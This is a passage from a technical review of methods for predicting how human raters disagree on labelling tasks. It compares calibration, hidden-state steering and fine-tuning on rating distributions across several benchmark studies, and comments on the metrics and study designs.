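Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the single number with a matrix *W* and a list of offsets *b*:

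new forecast = softmax(*W* ln *q* + *b*),

where *q* is the model's original forecast and softmax is the conversion from scores to probabilities used above. The offsets raise or lower particular labels, and the matrix lets the probability of one label affect the forecast for another. On a five-point scale there are 30 numbers to fit. Temperature scaling is the special case in which *W* divides everything by *T* and *b* is zero.

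Unlike temperature scaling, this method can reorder items even when there are only two labels. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a share of 0.88 on one post and 0.27 on another. The second looks more disputed because its share is closer to 0.5. If the model calls posts offensive much more readily than the raters do, calibration might lower the logit for "offensive" by 2 on every post. The shares become 0.50 and 0.05, so the first post now looks more disputed. The ranking has changed, possibly for the better, even though the formula has learned only how readily the raters call posts offensive in general.

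*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared these methods with several others on 14 benchmarks. One alternative comes from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), which found that models rating translations used the most positive labels far more than people did. Its correction uses only the model's top-ranked label. Every item the model rates 4, for example, gets the same forecast, which is the usual spread of human ratings for those items.

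The other alternative, NAPHA, comes from *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026). It sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the model's forecast, then trains a small neural network to correct each group, so confident and uncertain forecasts can receive different corrections. In its original form, the method starts from the shares the model states, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

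### The comparison on 14 benchmarks

The benchmarks cover ratings of summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and code, along with natural language inference, sentiment, and moral verdicts on personal anecdotes. Eleven use rating scales, mostly with three raters per item. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human ratings. Lyu and colleagues used natural logarithms, so the maximum distance is 0.83 instead of 1.

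| Correction | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to human shares | 0.476 |
| NAPHA, from probabilities | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 |
| One fixed forecast per model label | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Learned change to hidden states | 0.352 |

The uncorrected score of 0.565 comes from the probabilities of the rating tokens when the model was asked for its own rating, so it doesn't measure direct prompting. Stated shares were much more accurate than token probabilities in Meister and colleagues' study, so asking for the shares might remove some of the error that calibration removes here. Lyu and colleagues also applied NAPHA to token probabilities, and had to rebuild it without the original code. Their result therefore doesn't show how well NAPHA corrects stated shares.

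The best method in the table is Lyu and colleagues' own, Human-Residual Steering. It changes the model's internal calculation while it processes an item, but leaves the model's weights as they were. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads the item and the request for a rating, and computes its ordinary logits for the possible ratings.
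2. A small linear function takes these logits and the hidden state from one layer, usually the 22nd of 28, and outputs eight numbers.
3. Each number determines how far to push the hidden state in one of eight learned directions.
4. The remaining layers process the altered hidden state as usual and produce new probabilities, which are the forecast.

The new hidden state is *h* + α*Va*, where *V* contains the directions, *a* contains the eight numbers, and α sets the overall strength. On one benchmark, the method used 16 directions instead of eight. Training adjusts the directions and the linear function, which together contain at most about 115,000 numbers, to fit individual human ratings on the training items. On rating scales, it minimises the ranked probability score, which penalises a forecast more the further it is from the actual rating. Once trained, the method needs no human ratings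 for new items. It needs access to the model's internals, so it won't work on a model that users can only query.

It had the lowest distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Across four models, it beat the best calibrator in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though Lyu and colleagues picked that calibrator after seeing the test results. The gains were small, averaging about 0.02 for each model. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels reached 0.338.

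### How much comes from a dataset's usual ratings?

Most of the improvement requires little knowledge of individual items. Giving one fixed forecast per model label reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.393, about four-fifths of the improvement from the hidden-state method. The label contains information about the item, so the improvement doesn't come only from matching the overall distribution of ratings in the dataset. But the method can make only as many different forecasts as there are labels, and it ignores the model's confidence.

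The average also hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | One forecast per label | Dirichlet calibration | Hidden-state method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.772 | 0.622 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.159 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.786 | 0.615 | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.241 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| Sentiment (DynaSent) | 0.342 | 0.360 | 0.373 | 0.324 | 0.302 |

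The two summary benchmarks account for about 40% of the average improvement from both Dirichlet calibration and the hidden-state method. They use the expert ratings from SummEval, and about 85% of those ratings are 5 out of 5. On these benchmarks, a forecast of equal shares for all five ratings would have been more accurate than the uncorrected model, since that forecast can never be more than 0.65 away from the actual shares.

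Lyu and colleagues did not report the score of a constant forecast, but the 85% figure is enough to estimate it. Suppose a forecaster predicts that all three experts will give every summary a 5. The distance is 0 if they do, 0.36 if one expert gives a different rating, 0.56 if two do, and 0.83 if all three do. If 15% of the ratings in the test set are below 5, the average distance must be between about 0.12 and 0.17. The hidden-state method averages 0.20 on these two benchmarks and Dirichlet calibration averages 0.25, so both seem to do worse than always predicting that all three experts will give a 5.

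This is partly a result of how the measure works. At least 55% of the summaries must have received three 5s, because each of the others accounts for at least one of the lower ratings. For the summaries with three 5s, the constant forecast is exactly right, while a sensible forecast of 85% for "5" and 15% for "4" is 0.23 away. The distance can therefore penalise a forecaster for allowing for disagreement that usually doesn't appear among three raters. This may also have happened on the sentiment benchmark, where temperature scaling slightly increased the distance but reduced the squared error from 0.72 to 0.53. A lower distance on data like these is poor evidence that a method can predict disagreement.

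On the other two benchmarks in the table, temperature scaling did better than one fixed forecast per label, and on the sentiment benchmark even the uncorrected probabilities did. The model's confidence therefore seems to contain some information about how people divide, beyond the label it chose. The evidence from ChaosNLI is weaker, because the training items came from ordinary data while the test items are ones that had split raters.

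Lyu and colleagues compared methods by rank correlation on 14 benchmarks. The hidden-state method beat Dirichlet calibration on 12 of them, and seven of those wins were statistically significant. The correlation is presumably between predicted and observed spread, because three of the benchmarks have unordered labels and therefore no average rating to correlate. If so, the hidden-state method ranks items better, but the number of wins does not show how much better. The most direct measure would be how strongly predicted disagreement correlates with observed disagreement, which Lyu and colleagues do not report.

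A further experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It estimated the overall share of ratings that call an answer helpful, using human labels for only a tenth of the answers and a model's forecasts for all of them. The labelled tenth already reveals the average, so a constant forecast would add almost nothing. Forecasts help only if they capture differences between items. The table gives the gain in precision as the percentage of extra human labels needed to match it. The second column is for a similar task, estimating how often raters prefer the second of two pieces of code.

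| Forecasts | Helpfulness of answers | Preference between pieces of code |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +2% | −40% |
| Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Hidden-state method | +38% | +39% |

A gain of 39% means that the forecasts removed about 28% of the variance in the estimate. The equivalent figures for Dirichlet calibration are 17% and 21%. So on these two tasks, the hidden-state method captures more information about individual items than the calibrator does. It predicts the share of raters who will choose a side, which helps to predict disagreement but isn't the same thing. The gains also don't account for the thousands of labelled items used for training.

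### The oracle result

Lyu and colleagues also calculated how close the forecasts could get to the human ratings with the right correction for each item. For every test item, they used its human ratings to search for the smallest change to the hidden state that would make the model's output match them. This "oracle" reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.179 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.490 to 0.184 for Llama 3.1 8B.

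This result shows that changing one hidden state can make the later layers output almost any spread of ratings. It does not show that the model already encoded where people would split, because that information came from the test items' own ratings. Anyone who had those ratings could get a distance of zero more easily by using them as the forecast. Lyu and colleagues therefore present the oracle as a diagnosis of what can be corrected, not as a predictor.

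The corrections were also simple. Restricting them to eight shared directions kept 84% of the oracle's improvement for Qwen and 99% for Llama. This is partly to be expected, because the benchmarks have only three to six possible labels. A forecast over five labels has four numbers that can vary freely, so a correction doesn't need many directions to reach any forecast. The paper makes a similar point about the small number of outputs. In a test on one benchmark, starting the training from eight random directions worked about as well as starting from the oracle's (0.429 against 0.433), so the learned method doesn't seem to depend on the oracle's directions.

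0.179 is not a realistic target either, because the oracle copies the votes of the particular raters who saw each item, including the part due to chance. If three raters vote on a two-label item, a forecaster who knows the population's true shares will be off by 0.21 on average when the population is split evenly, and by 0.20 when it is split 90/10. A perfect forecaster would therefore score worse than the oracle on items like these. The gap between 0.352 and 0.179 combines what the method failed to learn with what nobody could have predicted, and the study gives no way to separate them.

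### Moving a correction to another benchmark

If calibration mostly learns how one group of raters uses a particular scale, a correction should work badly on data from raters with different habits. Lyu and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks with five-point scales, training the correction on one and testing it on the other six. The table shows the average ranked probability score, where lower is better.

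| Correction | Trained on another benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Hidden-state method | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.825 | not reported |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.732 | 0.489 |

Every method still improved on the uncorrected model, but the hidden-state method lost more than half its advantage and fell behind temperature scaling, which fits only one number. Transfer worked best between benchmarks with similar ratings. A correction trained on the fluency of summaries scored 0.201 on their consistency, almost the same as one trained on consistency (0.199). The same experts rated both qualities on the same summaries, and they gave many 5s for each. Corrections trained on conversations or chatbot answers made the forecasts worse for several qualities of summaries.

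A team will therefore probably need some labels from its own raters. It may not need many, since Dirichlet calibration with 100 training items came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks. With 1,000 sentiment items, the hidden-state method did slightly better (0.482 against 0.491). These counts exclude the separate validation sets, which had about 300 to 3,700 items, each with several ratings.

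Corrections can also make good forecasts worse. Among the quarter of chatbot answers on which the uncorrected model did best, the trained methods worsened between 71% and 84% of the forecasts. Some of this is unavoidable, because a forecast can be in the best quarter by luck, and any sensible correction will then move it away from the actual votes. But a team that uses forecasts for individual items should check how often the correction makes a forecast worse, as well as whether it helps on average.

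### Combining a forecast with a few labels

Another way to correct a forecast is to combine it with whatever labels an item already has. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats a model's forecast as if it were a certain number of extra votes, λ. If the model forecasts a share *q* for a label, and *c* of *n* raters have chosen it, the combined estimate is

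(λ*q* + *c*) / (λ + *n*).

Suppose λ is 5 and the model forecasts that 90% of raters will choose "follows", but only one of the first three raters does. The estimate becomes (5 × 0.9 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 69%. A statistical model fitted to existing labels sets λ for each item, using features such as its similarity to items that already have labels.

Lail tried this on ChaosNLI with GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model that was asked directly how the raters would divide. The distance between its forecasts and the human shares was about three times the distance between two halves of the raters. The model's average confidence in its forecasts was above 90 out of 100, but neither its confidence nor a forecast's entropy indicated how wrong the forecast was. The fitted λ was about five for nearly every item, so a forecast counted as much as roughly five human votes, but the method found almost no way to tell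 which forecasts were more reliable.

This limited how much it could help choose items for further labelling. Lail gave each item between zero and ten labels, then compared rules for picking the 10% of items that should receive more. Picking items by the entropy of the estimate reduced error by 8.2 units. Picking those where the method estimated the most uncertainty from missing information reduced it by 15.0, but picking the items with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, and the data did not show a clear difference between those two rules. Entropy did worse because it also favours items on which people really disagree, and another label won't resolve that disagreement. A project that wants accurate shares for all its items can therefore start with those that have the fewest labels, but one that wants to find the disputed items still needs a forecast that ranks items well by disagreement.

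## Fine-tuning on individual ratings

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can change which features of an item affect its predictions of disagreement. For example, a model might learn that sarcasm about politicians divides a group of raters while insults about appearance do not. It can learn this only from training data that preserve the raters' disagreement.

### Training on shares instead of majority labels

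Ordinary fine-tuning compares a model's forecast with the majority label. Three of the five raters chose "follows" on the stadium item, so the target for "follows" is 1. Training on label shares sets the target at 0.6 instead.

A loss function measures how far the forecast is from the target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If *q* is the forecast share for "follows" and the actual share is 0.6, the usual loss for the majority label is −ln *q*. Two common losses for shares are the squared error, (*q* − 0.6)², and the KL divergence, 0.6 ln(0.6/*q*) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − *q*)).

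| Forecast for "follows" | Majority-label loss | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.18 |

The majority-label loss keeps falling as the forecast approaches 1, so training on it teaches a model to ignore the two dissenters. KL divergence and squared error are both lowest at a forecast of 0.6. KL divergence penalises near-certainty more heavily, almost quadrupling between 0.90 and 0.99 while squared error rises by about two-thirds.

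Researchers can also train on the individual ratings without computing shares first. The average squared error over the five ratings is

0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*² = (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The 0.24 is the variance of the labels, which no forecast can reduce, so the best forecast is still 0.6. For the same reason, a model can learn shares from items with only one rating each if it sees enough similar items.

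### Small models trained on label shares

Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large with the squared error. These are encoders, which read a text and output a number instead of writing an answer. Each has about 400 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the smallest model they prompted. They trained both on 2,000 Gab posts, 2,000 Reddit comments and 1,250 pairs of chatbot answers.

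| Task | ModernBERT | DeBERTa-V3 | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.426 | 0.554 | 0.461 |
| Negative emotion | 0.487 | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Positive emotion | 0.277 | 0.336 | 0.274 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.249 | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.230 |

These are variance correlations, so higher is better. DeBERTa-V3 beat the best prompted model by 0.06 to 0.11 on the first four tasks, even though the prompted score is the highest of 30. Under the same rough assumptions as before, its hate-speech forecasts would identify about 94 of the 200 most disputed posts in a set of 1,000, compared with 83 for the best prompted model. ModernBERT scored lower than the best prompted model on hate speech, so training on shares doesn't guarantee an advantage.

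On chatbot preference, both encoders' correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Ni and colleagues don't explain this, but their other results suggest that the encoders hardly learned which answer raters preferred. The encoders' F1 scores for the majority label were 0.56 and 0.58, while the best prompted model reached 0.74. If the two answers in a pair win equally often, a model that always picked the same one would score 0.67.

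A model that can't tell items apart minimises its squared error by predicting the average share for every item. If that average is near one half, the predicted variances are nearly the same and don't show which items are disputed. Such a model would still do well on items chosen because raters split, as a constant guess of 0.5 does. On the high-disagreement pairs, the encoders' distribution errors were only 0.094 and 0.109, while every prompted model had an error of at least 0.17. The encoders' lower errors are therefore not evidence that they could identify disputed items.

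Too little training may be one reason for the failure. Ni and colleagues updated the weights after every 128 items and went through the data five times, for a total of about 50 updates on chatbot preference and 80 on the other tasks. That is not much training for learning to compare two long answers, a task that may require checking facts or code.

### Training larger models on shares

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to match the distribution of human ratings. Their loss weights the KL divergence from that distribution at 0.8 and the majority label at 0.2, which they included to keep training stable. They used 10,000 items from each of two language inference datasets, 5,104 ratings of news summaries, and human preferences between chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, and held out a fifth of each dataset for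 testing.

The preprint *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* reports these KL divergences for Qwen2.5-7B (lower is better). The last column gives the worst score a forecast of equal shares could get, assuming natural logarithms.

| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on majority labels | Trained on shares | Equal shares, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues' corpus | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
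| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| News summaries | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 1.61 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 1.10 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did worse on every dataset than a forecast that gives every label an equal share of raters. Its forecasts were token probabilities rather than shares it stated, so a model trained on majority labels is a fairer baseline. Training on the share of raters who chose each label produced better forecasts than training on majority labels on all four datasets, by a wide margin on language inference, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

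Chen and colleagues also altered the targets during training to allow for chance in the human votes. For each item, they searched for nearby vote shares that fit the model's current forecast less well and trained on those instead. Suppose a model forecasts 90% for "follows" on an item that split 60/40. The largest change they allowed could move the target to about 42/58, which pushes the forecast further from certainty.

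On MT-Bench, this step accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Without it, training on shares scored 0.83, the same as training on majority labels. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one rater, which makes the label share and the majority label identical. Switching from majority labels to shares is therefore unlikely to help much on its own when most items have a single rating.

Lyu and colleagues re-created the method from its description, because no code was available, and tested it on their 14 benchmarks. They trained small matrices added to Qwen2.5-7B's weights, a common way to fine-tune with less computation. The re-created method's predictions had an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.338 from the human ratings, compared with 0.352 for Lyu and colleagues' own hidden-state method and 0.377 for Dirichlet calibration. It beat the hidden-state method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks.

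The replication also avoids a possible problem with the original data on summaries. Chen and colleagues describe the summaries as rated by both experts and crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues used only the experts' ratings because they found that the five crowd ratings were identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records.

Fine-tuning seems to improve how well the model ranks items by disagreement, as well as how well it predicts the overall level. The fine-tuned model had a higher rank correlation, presumably between predicted and observed spread, than the hidden-state method on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Nine of those wins were significant, though the size of the differences is again unknown.

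Lyu and colleagues report that, for preferences between pieces of code, the rank correlation between forecast and actual average ratings rose from 0.17 to 0.63 after fine-tuning. The training set had 5,336 pairs, about four times as many as Ni and colleagues used for chatbot preference, and the model was more than 15 times the size of their encoders. Models can therefore learn preferences between answers to some extent, and Ni and colleagues' encoders may have failed because they were too small or had too little data. But predicting which answer raters prefer on average is easier than predicting how much they will disagree.

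Fine-tuning needs more data than calibration to be worthwhile. With 100 training items, it was slightly better than Dirichlet calibration on one of three benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. With 1,000 items on the sentiment benchmark, it was clearly better (0.451 against 0.491; lower is better). A team with a few hundred labelled items might start with calibration, which also takes much less compute.

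Evidence from another task, guessing the next word of a passage, also favours keeping all the answers. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained models on passages for which about 40 people had each guessed the next word. They measured the total variation distance between the models' guesses and people's.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
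| The word in the original text | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Distance between two halves of the people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

For both models, training on just the most common answer produced most of the improvement, and using all the answers added more for Mistral than for GPT-2. The training also made Mistral worse at questions with a single correct answer, so a team that fine-tunes a model to forecast disagreement should probably keep the original for other work.

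### Learning from one vote per item

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from a fixed number of labels when they are spread over many items. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B to write the probability that a member of a population would prefer the second of two chatbot answers. One version was trained by imitation on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, and the other by reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each.

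In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes a probability *p* and receives a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the vote went to the second answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of the population prefers the second answer. The average reward is 0.70 if the model always writes 1, 0.75 if it writes 0.5, and 0.79 if it writes 0.7, which is the maximum. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to push a model towards single answers if the reward favours accurate shares.

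The table gives the average squared error on 1,000 new comparisons with ten votes each.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence after written reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitation, ten votes per comparison | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per comparison | 0.076 | 0.089 |

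Reinforcement learning did best for both models, but with a squared error of 0.076, its forecasts still typically miss by about 28 percentage points. With ten votes per comparison, chance can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so most of it comes from the forecasts themselves. Temperature scaling beat imitation on Gemma even though it fits only one number. The untrained models seem to have output their confidence that an answer was better instead of a forecast of the votes, so the study doesn't show how much training improves on direct prompting.

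Li and colleagues conclude that many comparisons with one vote each are more useful than fewer comparisons with ten votes each. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the single-vote version learned by reinforcement learning and the ten-vote version by imitation. Imitation treats a probability as text, so writing 0.5 instead of 0.6 can be penalized as much as writing 0.1. The reward in reinforcement learning depends on how far off the number is. Running reinforcement learning on the 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each would show how much of the advantage comes from the larger number of comparisons.

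Training also reduced the effect of the order in which the answers appeared. Swapping two answers should turn a forecast of 70% for one position into 30%. Before training, Qwen's forecasts for the two orders deviated from this rule by 35 percentage points on average, and it favoured the same answer in both orders only half the time. After reinforcement learning, the average deviation was 10 points, and it favoured the same answer 90% of the time. Order effects as large as those before training could also help explain why prompted models forecast disagreement poorly when comparing chatbot answers.

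Li and colleagues collected the votes in this study from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people, giving it a randomly chosen persona (a short description of someone to imitate) for each vote. The experiment therefore resembles training a model to predict disagreement among model raters, and it suggests that such training can work. However, all the raters were the same model with different personas. Separate models would also disagree because they have different habits of judgment, and the study doesn't test whether a model can be trained to predict that disagreement.

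### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without first building a reward model. For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]).

*y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training limits changes to the model. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

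In *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification*, Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary. Three raters had judged whether a term in each sentence was hateful, and the models had to predict whether all, most, half, few or none of the raters found it hateful. For a sentence that uses the word "idiot" about people who cycle without a helmet, the preferred answer begins "All of the annotators think" and the rejected one begins "Few of the annotators think".

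The two fine-tuned models were both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and one had already gone through RLHF. The main score averages F1 over the four categories that occur with three raters.

| Model | F1 before DPO | F1 after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier RLHF | 0.308 | 0.311 | 38.2% | 38.7% |
| Without earlier RLHF | 0.271 | 0.240 | 39.0% | 37.6% |

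Always answering "none" would have been right 33% of the time. Loftus and colleagues conclude that DPO improves the model with earlier RLHF, but the gain was 0.003, which could easily be chance. The trained models also almost never identified terms that all three raters found hateful (F1 of 0.07).

The study always paired each correct word with the same wrong one, which may have limited what the models could learn, because training never directly compared the correct word with the remaining options. The prompt also offered "half", which three raters can never produce, so a model that correctly expected the population to split evenly could choose "half" and always be marked wrong. Even without that option, no forecaster could be right more than 37.5% of the time on evenly split terms, because the most likely results of three votes, "most" and "few", each occur 37.5% of the time. The study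 is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

### Patterns in the text and habits of the raters

A model trained on individual ratings might learn which texts divide people, or it might learn how particular raters behave. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

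On new texts by known raters, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the number made no substantial difference. The number contains no information about the person, so the model must have learned each rater's habits from their earlier ratings, for example that rater 72 seldom calls anything offensive.

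Even the small benefit from demographic details seems to come mostly from the model recognising individual raters. The benefit was largest for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so that the description identified a single person. Predictions did not consistently improve for raters with common combinations.

Knowing who the raters are can still help a model predict disagreement. If it predicts ratings of 1, 1 and 4 for three known people, it has also predicted how they disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that raters' identifying numbers brought the predicted distribution of ratings closer to the real one, mainly on texts that divided people.

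This comparison probably favours the identifying numbers. If the predicted distribution is made up of one predicted rating per person, a model that sees only the text gives everyone the same rating, and so predicts no disagreement on any text. Ni and colleagues' encoders also saw only the text, but they could predict a split because they learned from the share of raters who chose each label. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test a model of that kind, so it is unclear whether knowing who the raters are would improve on one.

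The result suggests that a project with a permanent team of raters could train on their past ratings to forecast how that team will split, while a project that recruits new crowd workers for every batch would do better to train on label shares.

### New raters and new tasks

When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people whose ratings were not in the training data, adding identifying numbers or demographic details to the text improved its predictions negligibly, if at all. The identifying numbers were new to the model and so could not have helped, but the demographic details could have if the model had learned how groups tend to rate.

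Results for demographic details differ between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. The raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' own study all lived in the United States, and the study had only four facts about each one, so its result might not hold for differences between countries or for more relevant traits, such as political attitudes.

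Fine-tuning also loses much of its benefit on new tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' transfer test, the fine-tuned model's ranked probability score (lower is better) averaged 0.786 on benchmarks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.450 when it was trained on the benchmark being tested. Dirichlet calibration transferred better, scoring 0.732, so fine-tuning was slightly better than calibration only when it had labels from the task being tested.

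Li and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 comparisons from PandaLM, a dataset in which three human experts judged each pair of answers. The reinforcement-learning version of Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But they scored the models only on the majority verdict, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on simulated votes can predict how people will split. They could check this without collecting new labels by comparing the model's probabilities with the three experts' individual votes.
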